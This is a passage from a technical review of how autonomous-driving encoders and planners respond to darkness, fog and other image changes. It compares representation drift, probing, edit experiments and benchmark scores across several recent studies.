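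CKA can also fall sharply when nothing important has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that moving some of the representations far enough in one direction can bring the score close to zero, even if that direction has no effect on the next layer. A single outlier among thousands is enough, so one frame full of headlamp glare could have this effect in a driving dataset. They also cite earlier work in which CKA barely changed when minor components were removed, although useful information became much harder to read from the representation. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) notes that intermediate CKA values have no intuitive meaning. For example, a CKA of 0.9 between day and night cannot be converted into a number of missed pedestrians.

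A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read one specific property from a frozen network's representation, such as whether a pedestrian is within 30 m. If a probe trained on daytime images fails at night, the researcher can train a new one on night images. If the new probe works, the information is still there but in a different form, which a planner trained mostly by day may not be able to use. If the new probe also fails, the information may be gone, or it may be in a form too complicated for a linear classifier to read.

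Even a successful probe does not show that the planner uses the property. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), a study of language models, explains that two features can lie in different directions without the model using them independently. The study therefore tested this by changing the representation and observing the output. Researchers have since applied the same approach to driving.

### Drift and hazard verdicts on altered road images

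*Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection* (Richards, 2026) is the most direct test of whether drift predicts a changed decision on road images. It uses CLIP with frozen weights. CLIP is a network that converts images and text into vectors of length 1, so that a picture and a sentence describing it are close together.

Richards wrote six hazardous prompts, such as "a pedestrian crossing the road", and five non-hazardous ones, such as "a clear lane ahead". If z is the list for the image, h the list for a hazardous prompt and n the list for a non-hazardous one, the hazard score is

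Λ = max(z·h) − max(z·n)

The hazard score is the image's similarity to the best-matching hazardous prompt minus its similarity to the best-matching non-hazardous prompt. A positive score counts as a hazard. Richards took 2,000 images from BDD100K, a large collection of road scenes, and altered each in seven ways at five severities, producing 70,000 altered images. For each altered image, Richards recorded the Euclidean drift, the change in the hazard score, and whether its classification changed.

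| Alteration | Rank correlation of drift with score change | Verdicts flipped | Hazard to no hazard | No hazard to hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.71 | 10.8% | 10.2% | 0.7% |
| Lower resolution | 0.62 | 5.9% | 4.1% | 1.8% |
| Gaussian blur | 0.59 | 16.2% | 13.5% | 2.7% |
| Low light | 0.55 | 15.4% | 12.0% | 3.4% |
| Motion blur | 0.46 | 24.2% | 20.1% | 4.2% |
| Fog | 0.35 | 10.8% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
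| Occlusion | 0.27 | 17.8% | 2.5% | 15.3% |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean that images with more drift always had larger changes in score. The correlation for low light was 0.55, so drift accounts for only about 31 per cent of the variation in the ranks. Darkening flipped 15.4 per cent of verdicts, nearly four in five of them from hazard to no hazard.

Fog had a weaker correlation than low light but caused fewer flips, split almost evenly between the two directions. It flipped the same number of verdicts as JPEG compression, whose correlation was twice as high. The correlation therefore indicates how well drift tracks the score, but is a poor guide to how dangerous an alteration is. Motion blur flipped the most verdicts, although the representation moved relatively little for the change in score. A drift limit set using compressed images would be too lenient for blurred ones.

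The motion blur result also matters for night driving, when camera exposures are longer. Richards applied darkness and blur separately, so the figures do not show how often the two together would reverse a verdict.

The darkening was also milder than real darkness. It reduced the brightness of a finished image to between 80 and 20 per cent of the original. If a real sensor received a fifth of the light, its ratio of signal to photon noise would fall by more than half, but dimming a finished image leaves that ratio almost unchanged. Dimming also does not add headlamp beams, glare or bright reflections from a wet road.

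The "missed hazards" also need careful interpretation. Richards compared each verdict with CLIP's verdict on the original image, not with a human label, so some flips may have corrected a false alarm. The direction of the flips also depends on how many originals counted as hazardous, which the paper does not report, though the reversed pattern for occlusion shows that this can't be the whole explanation. A score of zero is a convenient dividing line, but it has no established connection to the point at which a car should brake.

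This short workshop paper shows that, for a real image encoder and real road scenes, similar amounts of drift can have very different effects on a decision. But it covers only one kind of hazard score, which is not used to control a car. A planner trained on road scenes might be more or less sensitive to the same drift.

### How far the hazard score can move

The scatter plots in the study have a clear upper edge: large changes in the score occur only with appreciable drift. Part of the reason is mathematical. Suppose that the best-matching prompts, h and n, are the same before and after the alteration. If z′ is the altered image's representation and Λ′ its score, then

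Λ′ − Λ = (z′ − z)·(h − n)

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the dot product of two vectors to the product of their lengths. Therefore

|Λ′ − Λ| ≤ ‖h − n‖ × ‖z′ − z‖

The score can change by no more than the drift multiplied by the distance between the two prompts.

The condition often fails. In low light, the leading hazardous prompt stayed the same for 93.6 per cent of images, but the leading non-hazardous prompt stayed the same for only 71.0 per cent, so at least 29 per cent of images broke the condition. Many of these changes may mean little, since "a normal highway scene" and "a normal driving scene" are close to synonyms. Under motion blur, the leading hazardous prompt stayed the same for only 30.6 per cent of images, so at least 69 per cent broke the condition.

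Richards concludes that this upper bound cannot be guaranteed when the leading prompts change. A looser bound holds whether or not they change. Each prompt's list has length 1, so the image's similarity to any one prompt can change by at most the drift. The highest similarity in a group therefore cannot change by more than the drift either. The hazard score is the difference between two such maxima, so it can change by at most twice the drift. A slightly longer argument reduces the factor from 2 to the largest distance between any hazardous and any non-hazardous prompt.

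Both bounds are too loose to be of much practical use. Richards estimated the distance between prompts at 0.70 to 1.10, depending on the choice of prompts, whereas the upper edge of the plotted data has a slope of only about 0.05 to 0.07. For a drift of 0.3, the bound with fixed prompts allows a change in score of 0.21 to 0.33, and the looser bound allows 0.6, but the plots suggest a maximum of about 0.02. An engineer who trusted only verdicts that the bound guarantees would reject many stable ones.

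The direction of the drift explains the gap. Where the leading prompts stay the same, a slope of 0.07 and a prompt distance of 0.70 correspond to a cosine of 0.1, so even the most damaging drift was nearly perpendicular to the direction that separates hazard from no hazard. However, the slope is Richards's estimate by eye, not a certified bound, and a different kind of lighting could exceed it.

### Editing a representation to see whether the plan follows

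Correlations between drift and decisions do not show which part of the change was responsible. Researchers can test this by changing one part of the representation and keeping the rest fixed. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this with predictions about other vehicles.

The experiment used three models: one that learned by imitating recorded drivers, one that learned by trial and error in simulation, and SMART, an existing model that predicts how several vehicles will move. None takes camera images. The first two receive the speeds and sizes of vehicles, information about their goals, and points from a map, while SMART uses past positions and headings. The experiment therefore does not test the effects of lighting or any other cause of perception faults.

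The researchers first trained linear probes to read where another vehicle would be one to four seconds later, on a grid of 64 cells around the car. Other probes read the car's own planned position. They compared each probe with one trained on the raw input, to check that the network had added something. In the imitation model, the probes for other vehicles scored below 10 per cent on a measure that weights all cells equally, while those for the car's own plan scored more than 50 per cent. Before simulated collisions, the signal for the nearby vehicle became clearly concentrated only in the last second.

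A probe also supplies a direction in the representation along which a given future position becomes more likely. The researchers added a multiple of this direction to the numbers for one other vehicle in an early layer, ran the rest of the network, and read the car's plan from a later layer. In some scenes they moved the other vehicle's predicted path in front of the car to see whether the plan would avoid it. In others they replaced a wrong prediction with the correct one to see whether the plan improved.

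| Model | Plan followed, conflict introduced | Plan followed, error corrected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 | 36 of 59 |
| Trial and error | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 | 37 of 58 |
| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 | 40 of 64 |

The plan followed the edit in a little over 60 per cent of cases for every model. This is much better evidence that the planners use these predictions than a probe alone would give. But success varied with the manoeuvre. The imitation model changed its route in 20 of 23 cases but sped up in only 4 of 15. A more accurate representation also does not guarantee a better plan. In two of the failures with SMART, the researchers corrected another vehicle's predicted path, but the car's own plan turned the wrong way.

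The plan in this experiment is also a probe's reading of a later layer, so no simulated car drove the edited path. Each grid cell is 12.5 m on each side, almost the distance a car covers in a second at 50 km/h, so a plan in which the car brakes half a second earlier could remain in the same cell. The researchers chose the scenes and labelled them by hand. They show the effect of random edits in only a few examples, without counting the outcomes. Some of these edits left the plan unchanged, and others corrupted it.

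The same method could help diagnose failures at night. A developer could take a night image in which the car fails to brake, restore only the pedestrian's part of the representation to its daytime value, and rerun the planner. If the car then brakes, the change in that part caused the failure. If it does not, the developer could then examine the rest of the representation or the planner.

### Drift as a warning

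Drift is more informative about conditions than about individual images. In *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie*, Sabour, Khasahmadi and Zhao (2026) measured drift in image classifiers under 15 kinds of corruption, each at five severities. For each of the 75 combinations, they divided the average drift by the average length of the clean representations, then averaged the result over the network's layers. This measure correlated with classification error at 0.73 on one standard dataset and 0.78 on another.

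Some of that agreement arises because severe corruption increases both drift and error. With severity held fixed, the correlations fell to 0.63 and 0.53, with 95 per cent intervals of 0.39 to 0.83 and 0.19 to 0.77. Each data point also averages 10,000 or 50,000 images, which smooths out the differences between individual images that weakened the relationship in Richards's study. The results concern classifiers, but they support a modest use of drift in driving. A team with thousands of possible combinations of light and weather could measure drift for all of them without labels and examine those with the most drift first. It should also examine a sample with low drift, because a case like the haze example would appear there.

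Sabour and colleagues also trained small additional modules to bring the representations of corrupted images closer to those of clean ones. The best version raised a classifier's accuracy by 16.6 percentage points under the most severe corruption on one dataset. This suggests that drift contributes to failure, though the training also matched the classifier's outputs to those for cleaner images, which could account for part of the gain.

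A limit on drift would not work as an acceptance test on its own. An encoder that produced the same numbers for every image would have no drift in any light, but no planner could drive from its output. Drift also should not always be small, because the planner's input has to change when a signal turns red or the road is wet. The scale of drift is arbitrary too. If a developer multiplied every number in the representation by ten and divided the planner's corresponding weights by ten, the Euclidean drift would be ten times as large but every plan would be the same. Steadier feature maps from an encoder such as DINOv3 are therefore not in themselves evidence of safer driving. Drift is also difficult to use for a live alarm, because a car in fog has no clear image of the same scene for comparison.

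To turn a limit on drift into a limit on how much the plan changes, an engineer would have to know how sensitive the planner is to drift in every relevant direction. In a test with paired images, it is simpler to run the planner on both representations and compare the plans.

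## Re-lighting the same scene and comparing the plans

To compare two plans fairly, a researcher copies the camera image from a recorded scene, changes the lighting in the copy, and runs the planner on both images. The car's speed, recent motion and route stay the same, and so does a diffusion planner's starting noise, so any difference between the plans comes from the edit. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) describes this procedure for edited front-camera images.

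A difference between the two plans can be attributed to the lighting only if the edit changed nothing else. No camera can record the same moment by day and by night, so the second image has to be artificial. A photometric filter recalculates the brightness and colour of each pixel with a formula. It leaves every object in place, but adds no street lamps, headlamp beams or reflections. An image generator can add these, but it may also shift a kerb or erase a pedestrian. The navdream benchmark of Wang, Zhou and colleagues uses a generator, as does *SparseWAM* (2026), which includes 400 NAVSIM frames turned into night scenes with street lights. For *SparseWAM*, two people checked every edited image for changes to the road, the other road users and the viewpoint, and rejected 1.82 per cent.

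### Six driving policies in an artificial night

A change in a plan is hard to judge without a comparison, so Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) made two separate edits to each frame in *Beyond the Leaderboard*. One removed a pedestrian near the car's path, and the other made the scene look like night. If a planner responds to the pedestrian and ignores the lighting, the first edit should change its plan much more than the second.

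The researchers tested six driving policies with their published weights. LTF, DiffusionDrive and DiffusionDriveV2 are specialised driving networks. SimLingo, AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5 are vision-language-action models, which are first trained on images and text and then learn to produce a driving path. Most of the results come from 88 Boston frames and 148 Singapore frames in nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded drives. The researchers repeated both edits on 246 NAVSIM scenes, also from Singapore.

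To remove a pedestrian, software outlined the person and filled the gap with plausible background. For the one policy with lidar, the researchers also deleted the laser points that fell on the pedestrian. The night edit is a photometric filter. It raises each brightness value to the power of 2.2, multiplies the result by 0.45, mutes the colours, and adds a blue tint and random noise. Before the tint and noise, the daytime coat and road of the earlier example would change as follows:

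- Coat: 0.45 × 0.60^2.2 = 0.146
- Road: 0.45 × 0.35^2.2 = 0.045

The difference between them shrinks from 0.25 to 0.10, but is still nearly four times the typical size of the added noise. An independent object detector found the pedestrian in all of the original images, in 89.9 per cent of the night versions and in 8.5 per cent of the images with the pedestrian removed.

Yang and colleagues then measured two displacements for each frame:

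F = average distance between the original plan and the plan without the pedestrian

I = average distance between the original plan and the plan for the night image

F and I both compare the car's planned positions every tenth of a second over 2.5 seconds. Dividing a policy's mean F by its mean I gives a single ratio. Suppose a policy plans to drive straight ahead at 5.0 m/s in the original scene, at 5.2 m/s without the pedestrian and at 5.8 m/s in the night version. After t seconds, the plan without the pedestrian differs from the original by 0.2t metres, and the night plan differs from it by 0.8t metres. Averaged over 2.5 seconds, F is 0.25 m and I is 1.0 m, so the ratio is 0.25.

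| Policy | Sensors | F ÷ I | Change in planned speed at "night" | Change in clearance to pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | Camera | 0.23 | +37% | −0.37 m |
| SimLingo | Camera | 0.23 | +16% | −0.47 m |
| LTF | Camera | 0.23 | +12% | −0.24 m |
| AutoVLA | Cameras | 0.44 | −0.3% | +0.005 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Cameras | 0.25 | −2% | +0.03 m |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | Camera and lidar | 0.47 | −8% | +0.15 m |

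Removing the pedestrian moved the plans less than half as far as the night edit did. The ratios ranged from 0.23 to 0.47, and every 95 per cent interval lies below 1. In the darkened scene, three policies planned to drive faster and pass closer to the pedestrian.

The night edit may have hidden some pedestrians, since the detector missed about one in ten. But this can explain only a small part of the effect, because removing the pedestrian changed the plans less than half as much as the night edit did. When the researchers kept only the edits the detector had verified, the ratios rose to between 0.30 and 0.64.

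A low ratio may reflect a small F rather than a large lighting effect. These policies hardly reacted to pedestrians. In the NAVSIM scenes, the researchers also set the car's input speed to 4 and 8 m/s, and found 787 cases in which the plan made without the pedestrian would have come within a metre of that person. Including the pedestrian moved the plan by at least half a metre and added at least half a metre of clearance in only 15 of those cases (1.9 per cent). In other scenes the pedestrian required no reaction, so the correct F was zero. A ratio of 1 is therefore a reference value that Yang and colleagues chose, with no established connection to safety. The changes in speed and clearance are easier to interpret.

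### Predictions for a second city

Yang and colleagues wrote down seven predictions from the Boston results before they calculated any for Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. They judged these on five policies, because NVIDIA had released Alpamayo 1.5 in the meantime and it replaced an earlier version in the study. Four predictions held:

- The night edit moved every policy's plans further than removing the pedestrian did.
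- The policies kept roughly the same order in how far they planned to drive.
- They also kept roughly the same order in how steady their plans were when the pedestrian required no reaction, though this result only just reached the threshold set in advance.
- SimLingo's plans hit pedestrians most often, at nearly the same rate whether or not the pedestrian was in the image.

Three predictions failed. Too many individual scores fell outside their Boston ranges, and two policies might have responded to pedestrians slightly more than predicted. The third prediction was about the directions in which the two edits moved the plans, and the result was the opposite. A developer could therefore expect the ratio to stay below 1 in another city, but should not expect it to keep the same value.

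None of the seven predictions concerned speed, so the increases of 12 to 37 per cent have not been tested in the same way. The frames from both cities also come from one dataset with one arrangement of cameras. However, the method needs few frames. Yang and colleagues estimate that 14 are enough to establish for each of these policies that the ratio is below 1.

### Is the changed plan wrong?

Yang and colleagues treat lighting as irrelevant to the correct plan, so their ratio gives no credit for sensible caution in the dark. *Hidden Hazards* (2026) instead controls where the image degradation falls relative to the hazard, then measures whether the plan accounts for the lost visibility. By that standard, a slower plan in the dark may be an improvement.

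A faster plan is hard to justify because it lengthens the stopping distance. With the half-second delay and braking rate of the earlier examples, a car needs about 9 m to stop at 30 km/h and 15 m at 41 km/h, which is 37 per cent faster. The plan may be faster because roads in the night-time training drives were emptier and the human drivers went faster, but the study did not examine this.

The percentages also have different baselines. In the original images, DiffusionDrive planned to cover half the distance the human driver did, so a plan 37 per cent faster would usually still fall well short of the human's. SimLingo planned to cover more than twice the human distance before the edit, which makes its further 16 per cent increase more worrying. However, SimLingo was trained in the CARLA simulator, so even the unedited street images differed from its training data.

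The filter also leaves out headlamps and glare, and its uniformly dark, bluish images may not resemble any real night drive in the policies' training data. Some of the change in the plans could therefore be a reaction to unfamiliar images rather than to darkness. Yang and colleagues intend to replace the filter with recorded or physically simulated lighting.

Because the test is open-loop, it cannot show whether a car would correct a faster plan a moment later or keep accelerating.

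This comparison cannot establish whether lidar caused DiffusionDriveV2's slower plans. DiffusionDriveV2 was the only policy with lidar, but it also differs from DiffusionDrive in its training. Average speeds hardly changed for AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5. A better test would run versions of one system with and without lidar.

### Lidar and the darkest images

In *RoboDriveVLM*, Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025) come close to such a test. They built two versions of a driving system around a vision-language model, which processes images and text. One version uses only cameras, and the other also uses lidar and radar. They compared both with four other systems on 5,689 nuScenes frames, which they darkened or brightened at three levels of severity with image-editing software. The lidar data was unchanged for the darkened frames, but some lidar points had errors for the brightened ones.

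Their benchmark measures how far each plan lies from the human driver's path and how often the car would hit something if it followed the plan. It does not compare a system's plan for a dark image with its plan for the original. The dark and bright results below are averages over the three levels.

| System | Path error: clean, dark, bright (m) | Collisions: clean, dark, bright (%) |
|---|---|---|
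| UniAD | 0.66, 0.84, 0.82 | 0.13, 0.35, 0.52 |
| VAD | 0.72, 0.77, 0.74 | 0.22, 0.45, 0.32 |
| DriveVLM | 0.69, 0.85, 0.81 | 0.29, 0.50, 0.45 |
| OpenEMMA | 0.95, 1.09, 1.08 | 0.58, 0.55, 0.53 |
| RoboDriveVLM, cameras only | 0.43, 0.65, 0.56 | 0.18, 0.31, 0.26 |
| RoboDriveVLM, with lidar and radar | 0.39, 0.57, 0.41 | 0.14, 0.25, 0.16 |

The averages hide a sharp rise in error in the darkest images. With lidar and radar, RoboDriveVLM's path error was 0.39 m in mild darkness and 0.40 m in moderate darkness, about the same as in clean images. In the darkest images it rose to 0.91 m, slightly worse than the camera-only version's 0.89 m, and the collision rate rose from 0.14 to 0.46 per cent. The lidar data still contained the shapes and positions of nearby objects, but the system did not use them well enough to compensate for the poor camera images. An extra sensor helps in the dark only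 if the planner has learned to rely on it when the camera image is poor.

A system's collision rate can also rise much more than its path error. Darkness increased VAD's path error by only 7 per cent but doubled its collision rate. A small sideways shift can be enough to hit a parked car while barely changing the average distance from the human's path. However, the collision rates are based on few events. UniAD's rate of 0.13 per cent on clean images corresponds to about seven frames, so its fourfold increase on bright images is less precise than it looks.

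OpenEMMA's collision rate fell slightly on altered images, but it was already the highest of the six. Its path error was 1.09 m at all three levels of darkness. The system also receives five seconds of past speed and curvature, and the constant error would make sense if its plans depended mainly on those inputs.

### Why the rankings change

In *GWMDriveVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison on 12,146 NAVSIM frames. They used the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS), which is the older, shorter form of EPDMS and runs from 0 to 100. The dimmed images have half the original brightness. DriveBase+ is the researchers' own model.

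| Model | Clean | Dimmed | Overexposed | Fog | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveBase+ | 91.27 | 91.03 | 91.06 | 89.33 | 86.02 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 90.91 | 90.40 | 90.64 | 88.70 | 85.09 |
| ReCogDrive-2B | 90.71 | 90.18 | 90.12 | 88.21 | 84.94 |
| Qwen-Drive | 90.50 | 89.91 | 90.29 | 89.01 | 88.72 |
| WAM-Flow | 90.35 | 87.98 | 88.60 | 82.57 | 78.28 |
| AutoVLA | 89.48 | 80.41 | 86.00 | 59.22 | 56.87 |
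| OneVL | 88.93 | 88.18 | 88.43 | 86.19 | 86.13 |
| NoRD | 85.80 | 84.10 | 84.70 | 79.87 | 79.99 |

Most models lost less than a point or two from dimming or overexposure, but several lost far more in artificial fog and snow. Fu and colleagues ranked 11 models in each condition and counted how many of the 55 pairs changed order relative to the clean ranking. Overexposure reversed 4 pairs, dimming 5, fog 10 and snow 17.

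Some reversals are unsurprising because the clean scores are so close. Before DriveBase+, the five best models were within 0.83 points of one another, so a small difference in how many points each loses can change their order. A small change in a plan can also change its score sharply, since a plan that leaves the drivable area gets zero. In 143 scenes, DriveBase+ produced plans that stayed within a metre of each other but scored at least 50 points apart, only because its random starting noise differed.

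Models also have different weaknesses. At a quarter of the original brightness, ReCogDrive-2B scored 88.47, ahead of OneVL at 86.33 and WAM-Flow at 82.85. Under heavy blur, ReCogDrive-2B came last of the three with 80.66, while WAM-Flow led with 86.77. Like Richards, the researchers applied darkness and blur separately.

The night filter changed AutoVLA's average planned speed by only 0.3 per cent in the tests by Yang and colleagues, but dimming lowered its score by 9 points in those by Fu and colleagues. Both results can be right, because large increases and decreases in speed may cancel out in the average, and a plan can leave the road at the usual speed. Yang and colleagues also looked only at frames with a pedestrian nearby, whereas Fu and colleagues used all kinds of scenes.

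### What reinforcement learning changes

Many of these models first learn to imitate human drivers and then train by reinforcement learning, which has them try out plans and favours those that score higher. Reinforcement learning raised the clean score of every model that Fu and colleagues could compare before and after, but its effect on robustness varied. The loss from dimming fell from 1.22 to 0.59 points in Qwen-Drive, rose from 1.10 to 1.70 in NoRD, and barely changed in ReCogDrive-2B.

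Before reinforcement learning, NoRD lost fewer points in dimmed images, partly because it made less use of its cameras. When Fu and colleagues replaced every camera image with plain grey, the earlier version's score fell by 18.6 points, and the score of the version trained with reinforcement learning fell by 17.7 points more than that. The later version also drove better in clear images, so it had more points to lose when the images deteriorated. A benchmark that reports only the loss from darkness would rank the earlier version higher, even though it scored almost 9 points lower in dimmed images.

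Reinforcement learning can also reduce a model's existing robustness. Fu and colleagues trained one planner by imitation on a mixture of clean, blurred and dimmed images. Blur and dimming lowered its score by an average of 0.38 points, compared with 2.20 for a planner trained only on clean images, and it scored at least as well on clean images. Reinforcement learning on clean images then increased the drop by 0.46 points. Under blur, the planner made somewhat more progress along the route but had more collisions and left less time to avoid them.

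Reinforcement learning can appear to help or harm a model depending on the score used. It raised ReCogDrive-2B's clean PDMS from 86.36 to 90.71 but lowered its EPDMS from 86.39 to 81.28. EPDMS fell mainly because it includes a check on whether consecutive plans agree, and the model's result on that check dropped from 86 to 28. The training reward did not include this check.

### Whether the stated reasons change with the plan

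Some vision-language-action models also write a short explanation of each plan. If the explanation changed whenever darkness altered the plan, it could help engineers find unsafe changes. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested this in *Lost in Fog* on Alpamayo R1, an earlier relative of Alpamayo 1.5. Both work at NVIDIA, which develops the model. They altered 1,996 recorded clips in eight ways, including two levels of fog, brightening, and darkening to 40 per cent of the original brightness.

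Darkening the scene increased the plans' average distance from the human driver's path only from 2.00 to 2.06 m, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet 51.7 per cent of the plans moved by more than 5 m on the study's measure of deviation, and 39 per cent of the explanations changed. Plans can move a long way without becoming less accurate on average. If a plan shifts from 2 m left of the human's path to 2 m right of it, it has moved 4 m but its error is the same. Benchmarks that compare each plan only with the human's path do not detect such changes.

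The formula behind the 5 m figure appears to square the differences between the plans at all 64 points of the path, add them up and take the square root. Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe a deviation of this size as enough to carry a car across several lanes at high speed, but under this formula a shift of just 0.63 m at every point would give √(64 × 0.63²) ≈ 5 m. Their other results support this reading of the formula. The average deviation across all the altered images was about 10 m, but the plans lay on average only about 2 m from the human's path both before and after the alteration, so they could not have been 10 m apart on average.

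Explanations and plans tended to change together. The average deviation on this measure was 21.8 m when the explanation changed and 4.1 m when it did not. The researchers counted any difference in wording as a change, but nearly all the changed explanations named a different action or object. In one case, the model's explanation changed from keeping distance from the vehicle ahead to staying in lane because nothing needed attention, and its stated confidence was the same for both.

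This does not show that the reasons determine the plan, since both could depend on the same faulty representation. When the researchers suppressed the explanation by limiting the model to a single unit of text, its path error in dark images rose from 2.04 to 2.37 m. Generating the explanation may therefore help planning, but the limit also removed computation that could have helped regardless of what the text said.

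A changed explanation was a useful but incomplete warning sign. It accompanied 63.5 per cent of the large deviations in dark images and was a false alarm in 12.8 per cent of the other cases. In roughly 380 of the 1,996 dark clips, the plan moved by more than the threshold while the explanation stayed exactly the same.

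## Changing the encoder and the training

When a planner's output changes with the lighting, the cause may be the encoder's representation or how the planner uses it. One way to investigate is to replace the encoder with one whose representation changes less with lighting, then repeat the test. Wang, Zhou and colleagues did this with the restyled street scenes in their navdream benchmark.

### Three planners with a frozen encoder

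An image generator redrew 2,304 NAVSIM scenes in ten styles, producing 23,040 test cases. Three styles change the light (dawn, dusk and dappled shade) and three change the weather or air (heavy rain, heavy snow and light dust). The other four are motion blur, digital noise, a faded photograph and the look of a computer game.

The researchers tested a regression planner (LTF), a diffusion planner (DiffusionDrive) and a scoring planner (GTRS-Dense), each in three versions:

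- The ordinary version has an encoder trained on NAVSIM's original images.
- The style-augmented version has the same encoder, but also trains on restyled scenes in five of the ten styles.
- The DINOv3 version uses a frozen DINOv3 encoder, which learned general visual features from a vast collection of unlabelled internet images. Training on the original images adjusts only the planner and a small adapter that feeds it.

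The scores below come from the other five styles, in scenes that the augmented version had not trained on.

| Planner | Version | EPDMS, original | EPDMS, restyled | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | Ordinary | 84.5 | 76.0 | 8.5 |
| LTF | Style-augmented | 85.2 | 81.9 | 3.3 |
| LTF | DINOv3 | 85.7 | 84.8 | 0.9 |
| DiffusionDrive | Ordinary | 87.3 | 80.4 | 6.9 |
| DiffusionDrive | Style-augmented | 86.6 | 82.0 | 4.6 |
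| DiffusionDrive | DINOv3 | 87.3 | 86.7 | 0.6 |
| GTRS-Dense | Ordinary | 87.9 | 82.9 | 5.0 |
| GTRS-Dense | Style-augmented | 87.9 | 85.2 | 2.7 |
| GTRS-Dense | DINOv3 | 87.8 | 87.2 | 0.6 |

All three planners lost less than a point with DINOv3. The ordinary LTF's planned path left the drivable area in 7.6 per cent of the original scenes and 12.5 per cent of the restyled ones, compared with 6.0 and 6.4 per cent with DINOv3. GTRS-Dense lost points partly because it made less progress. That may be sensible in heavy snow, but in one restyled scene it planned almost no movement.

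Style augmentation closed roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap with only about 4,600 restyled cases, so a larger and more varied set might do better. On a harder NAVSIM test without restyled images, style augmentation also scored about the same as DINOv3 for LTF (30.2 against 30.4) and GTRS-Dense (46.8 against 46.7).

The benchmark is weaker evidence about night driving because it has no full-night style, with headlamp beams and unlit roadsides. The paper does not identify the five styles used for scoring, so dawn and dusk may not be among them. Although the styles were new to the planners, DINOv3 was probably trained on many internet pictures of snow and sunsets, and on many old photographs.

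The generator may also have altered the scenes. Wang and colleagues describe the changes in geometry as negligible, but they do not report how many objects moved or disappeared, and heavy snow can cover lane markings. Such errors could exaggerate every planner's loss. They are less likely to explain why LTF lost 8.5 points with one encoder and 0.9 with another, since both encoders received the same images.

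### What fine-tuning undoes

DINOv3 is also much larger than the encoders it replaced, so the table cannot separate the effect of freezing it from the effects of its size and earlier training. Wang and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of freezing in a second experiment, in which they built two versions of LTF with the same smaller DINOv3 encoder. They froze the encoder in one version and fine-tuned it in the other, so that training on the driving task continued to adjust its weights.

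Both versions scored 86.4 on the original images, but on the restyled images the frozen version scored 84.5 and the fine-tuned version 79.9. On NAVSIM's standard test, the fine-tuned version scored slightly higher, 86.8 against 86.4, so a team that relied on that test would choose the version that is less robust to restyling.

The LTF results suggest that most of the improvement came from freezing the DINOv3 weights. The ordinary version lost 8.5 points, the fine-tuned DINOv3 version 6.5, the frozen version 1.9 and the larger frozen version 0.9.

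Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes the encoder rely on textures specific to the training images. In tests by Fu and colleagues, reinforcement learning on clean images also made a planner somewhat less robust.

There is good evidence that freezing the encoder produces steadier plans, but weaker evidence that it does so by reducing representation drift. Wang and colleagues plotted the features of one scene in every style. DINOv3's features for each part of the scene stayed close together, while those from the ordinary GTRS-Dense encoder scattered. The researchers did not measure drift across the benchmark or check whether scenes with less drift had better plans.

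A frozen encoder also needs a capable adapter, because its features were not designed for planning. With a two-layer adapter, LTF scored 81.4 on NAVSIM's standard test. Using four layers raised the score to 84.4, and adding a stage that combines neighbouring parts of the image raised it to 86.6.

The encoder's earlier training also matters. On Waymo's end-to-end driving dataset, *FROST-Drive* (2026) found that a frozen encoder from a 72-billion-parameter vision-language model outperformed both a fully fine-tuned one and a frozen encoder trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The comparison measured driving performance in general, not the effect of changes in light.

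### Changing several conditions at once

The navdream test is open-loop. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, tested frozen encoders in closed loop with VISTA, a simulator that turns recordings of real drives into the views a car would have if it steered differently. They varied five factors: rural or urban roads, season, weather, day or night, and whether the other road users were cars or animals.

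In the main comparison, every network trained on dry, rural, daytime summer drives and then drove in conditions that differed in one, two or three factors. Each run lasted 200 steps at 30 steps per second, or just under seven seconds. The table gives average success in the changed conditions, and its last column shows how far a car at 50 km/h would travel while the network made one decision.

| Network | Average success | Time per decision | Distance travelled |
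|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, no foundation features | 57.2% | 17 ms | 0.2 m |
| With frozen DINO features | 84.0% | about 40 ms | 0.6 m |
| With frozen CLIP features | 86.4% | about 67 ms | 0.9 m |
| With frozen BLIP-2 features | 88.5% | 2,355 ms | 33 m |

Foundation features made a large difference, but BLIP-2's two-point gain over CLIP would be useless on a road. A car running BLIP-2 would travel 33 m between decisions, so it could not brake for the pedestrian 30 m ahead in the earlier example.

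Giving the vision transformer 16 frames instead of one lowered its average success from 57.2 to 49.2 per cent. The network did not learn to use the earlier frames well, although such frames can contain information that the current one lacks.

Averaged over the networks, changing from day to night reduced success by 31 per cent, about the same as changing from rural to urban roads. Changing the other road users from cars to animals reduced it by 10 per cent, and moderate rain by 7 per cent. Individual networks varied widely around these averages. With BLIP-2 features, success at night was still 92.1 per cent.

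Testing one factor at a time can miss dangerous combinations. Suppose the car in the stopping example needs 21 m to stop and has 30 m. If darkness delays detection by 0.4 seconds, it needs 26.3 m. If rain reduces its braking from 7 to 5 m/s², it needs 26.2 m. With either change alone it stops in time, but with both it needs 31.8 m and hits the pedestrian.

Combinations of conditions can also be easier than their separate effects suggest. In Mallak and Maalouf's tests, the BLIP-2 network succeeded in 60.6 per cent of urban runs by day. If night had the same proportional effect in cities as on rural roads, urban success at night would have been about 56 per cent, but it was 84.8 per cent. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting restores useful edges. VISTA builds its scenes from recorded drives and does not re-light the same road, so the night recordings may also have come from easier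 streets.

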